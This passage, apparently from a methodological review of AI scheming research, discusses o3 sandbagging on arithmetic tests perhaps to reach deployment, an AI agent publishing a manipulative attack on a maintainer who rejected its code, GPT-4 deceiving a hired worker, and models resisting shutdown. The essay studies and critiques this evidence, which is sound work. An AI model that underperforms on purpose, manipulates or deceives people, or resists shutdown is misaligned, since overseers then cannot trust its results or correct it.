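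If o3 had taken any odd rule about high scores as a request to fail, its scores should also have fallen when the consequences were trivial. One of the post's authors accepted that these data answered an important objection to the earlier study, and said the post had overstated its conclusion about o3.

They still disagreed about the method. The critic argued that investigators can nearly always find some set of changes that makes misbehaviour disappear, and that a lab could use this to explain away a real problem. The author answered that they had designed the changes for R1 and applied them to o3 without searching for ones that worked. This is a good answer to the charge of searching, but not to the whole objection. The changes show that making the developers' intentions clearer is enough to stop o3 from sandbagging, but not that confusion was the only reason it had started. It could also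 have had a mild preference for deployment that it set aside once the developers' wishes were clear. The critic claimed only that some of the sandbagging was an attempt to reach deployment, and the evidence supports that better than it supports confusion alone.

### Reports from ordinary use

Artificial tests can't show how often models misbehave when people use them for real work. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for incidents reported between October 2025 and March 2026. They collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a conversation. An AI model filtered these down to 183,420, and a more capable model scored those from 0 to 9.

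A post counted if it scored at least 5. That score required clear evidence of behaviour that looked like misalignment or concealment, and a mundane explanation had to be less plausible. The scoring model was also told to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents, of which 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the 698 incidents "scheming-related", a category that includes misaligned behaviour without concealment and concealment without misalignment, so 698 is not a count of scheming cases. In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer who helped maintain a widely used software library rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The attack was manipulative, and nothing in the agent's standing instructions had been designed to cause it. But it was also public, and an excessive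 drive to get the code accepted explains it at least as well as a long-term plan does.

The rule about mundane error makes the count more cautious, but a single conversation may not contain enough information to apply it correctly. In the arithmetic test, R1 wrote that it had to get at least five answers wrong on purpose. A screenshot of that statement would look like strong evidence of scheming. Singh and Kroiz had to change the test to find that R1 had probably misunderstood the request, which someone with only a screenshot can't do.

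The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. The chosen AI model agreed with the human consensus at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the two human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70. This shows that the model applied the rules much as people would, but it does not show that the rules identify motives.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. Growing discussion of scheming is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. Growing use of AI agents might, since more use would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as before. To test that, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents carried out each month.

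### The chimpanzees who seemed to talk

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming is repeating the mistakes of ape language research in the 1960s and 1970s. Several teams at that time believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan.

The ape researchers recorded the most impressive sign combinations without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied every recorded exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. He also proposed that the apes kept making signs until they got food or attention, as in Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence", which was a string of requests for an orange. Nobody had ruled out this more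 mundane explanation.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find similar problems in studies of scheming. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 deceived a hired worker by posing as a blind person without mentioning that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and used it on the model's behalf. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though they may just have been bad moves. In a well-known sandbagging study, the researchers had told the models to give wrong answers, so the result might show only that models follow instructions.

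They also object to how researchers interpret conflicts between instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver between them, and nobody would be alarmed. A model that wavers between finishing its maths problems and shutting down may be doing the same thing in a more frightening scenario. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result fits this explanation well.

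Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions, a clearer theory of what would count as scheming, and less use of words such as "pretending", which appears 137 times in one paper on models that hide their values during training. They don't claim that scheming is unlikely in future systems.

The critics largely object that the studies lack likelihood ratios, because they show that a behaviour is probable if a model schemes but not that it is improbable otherwise. The forensics group answers much of this criticism by comparing rival explanations and by using tasks that the model can complete honestly and that don't push it towards misbehaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept several of the same criticisms and propose using reports from real use as a remedy. These reports help answer the charge that the scenarios are contrived, but even a large collection of screenshots is still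 anecdotal evidence.

The argument is less convincing when it compares an AI to an actor, whose behaviour on stage reveals little about what he would do elsewhere. Unlike an actor playing a thief, an AI playing one may be able to take money from real accounts. The comparison is therefore a reason to doubt what researchers infer about an AI's motives, but not to expect less harm.

### How the experiments compare with climate fingerprinting

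The table shows how far the AI studies have the three things that climate fingerprinting relies on.

| Study | Pattern derived in advance | Estimate of noise | Rival that predicts otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and variance | Partly, because a wrong goal should cause bias, but of no specified kind | Yes, usually from at least 30 answers per question | Incoherence does, ignorance does not |
| Kimi's shortcuts | Yes, but only the direction of change | Yes, from repeated runs | Yes, a misunderstanding |
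| Low arithmetic scores | Yes for o3, because the changes came from work on R1 | Yes, from repeated runs | A strong wish for deployment does, a weak one may not |
| Resistance to shutdown | Only that clear priorities should end confusion | A comparison with and without clear priorities | A strong drive to survive does, a weak one may not |
| Incidents on X | No | No, because nobody knows how often ordinary errors look like scheming | Mundane error, but only by judgement |

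Measuring bias is like testing whether a temperature map is unusual without knowing which pattern to look for. Researchers could make the measurement more like a fingerprint by predicting which wrong answers each cause would produce. If a test's answer key had errors and the model knew the key, a reward-seeker should give the key's wrong answers, while a model that simply didn't know the right answers should make other mistakes.

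AI researchers can estimate noise much more easily than climate scientists, because they can rerun the same model as many times as their budget allows. With 100 runs in each condition, the difference between two rates near 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The fall from 65% to 59% when the company moved to Sweden would then be indistinguishable from chance, while the fall from 65% to 35% without the ethical content would be more than four standard errors.

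But repeated runs measure only the randomness within one setting. In the funding email experiment, Kimi raised its concerns in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board and in 11% when writing to its landlords. Thousands of runs with the board would have given a precise figure that was badly wrong for the landlords. Longer control runs of a climate model have the same limitation.

The predictions also have a weaker basis than those in climate science. Physicists can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared in a laboratory, then calculate how much it should cool the stratosphere. The forensics group's predictions come mostly from common sense about people, such as the idea that someone avoiding work will take fewer shortcuts when there is less work. The group warns that models may not have coherent, human-like motives.

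Researchers can check such predictions on models whose motives they already know. The group has tried a crude version in which two models send money to the same wrong account. One has secret instructions to do so. The other is trying to pay a friend, but the researchers have changed one letter of the friend's address wherever it appears. The payments are identical, so an investigator has to find another test in which the two models would behave differently.
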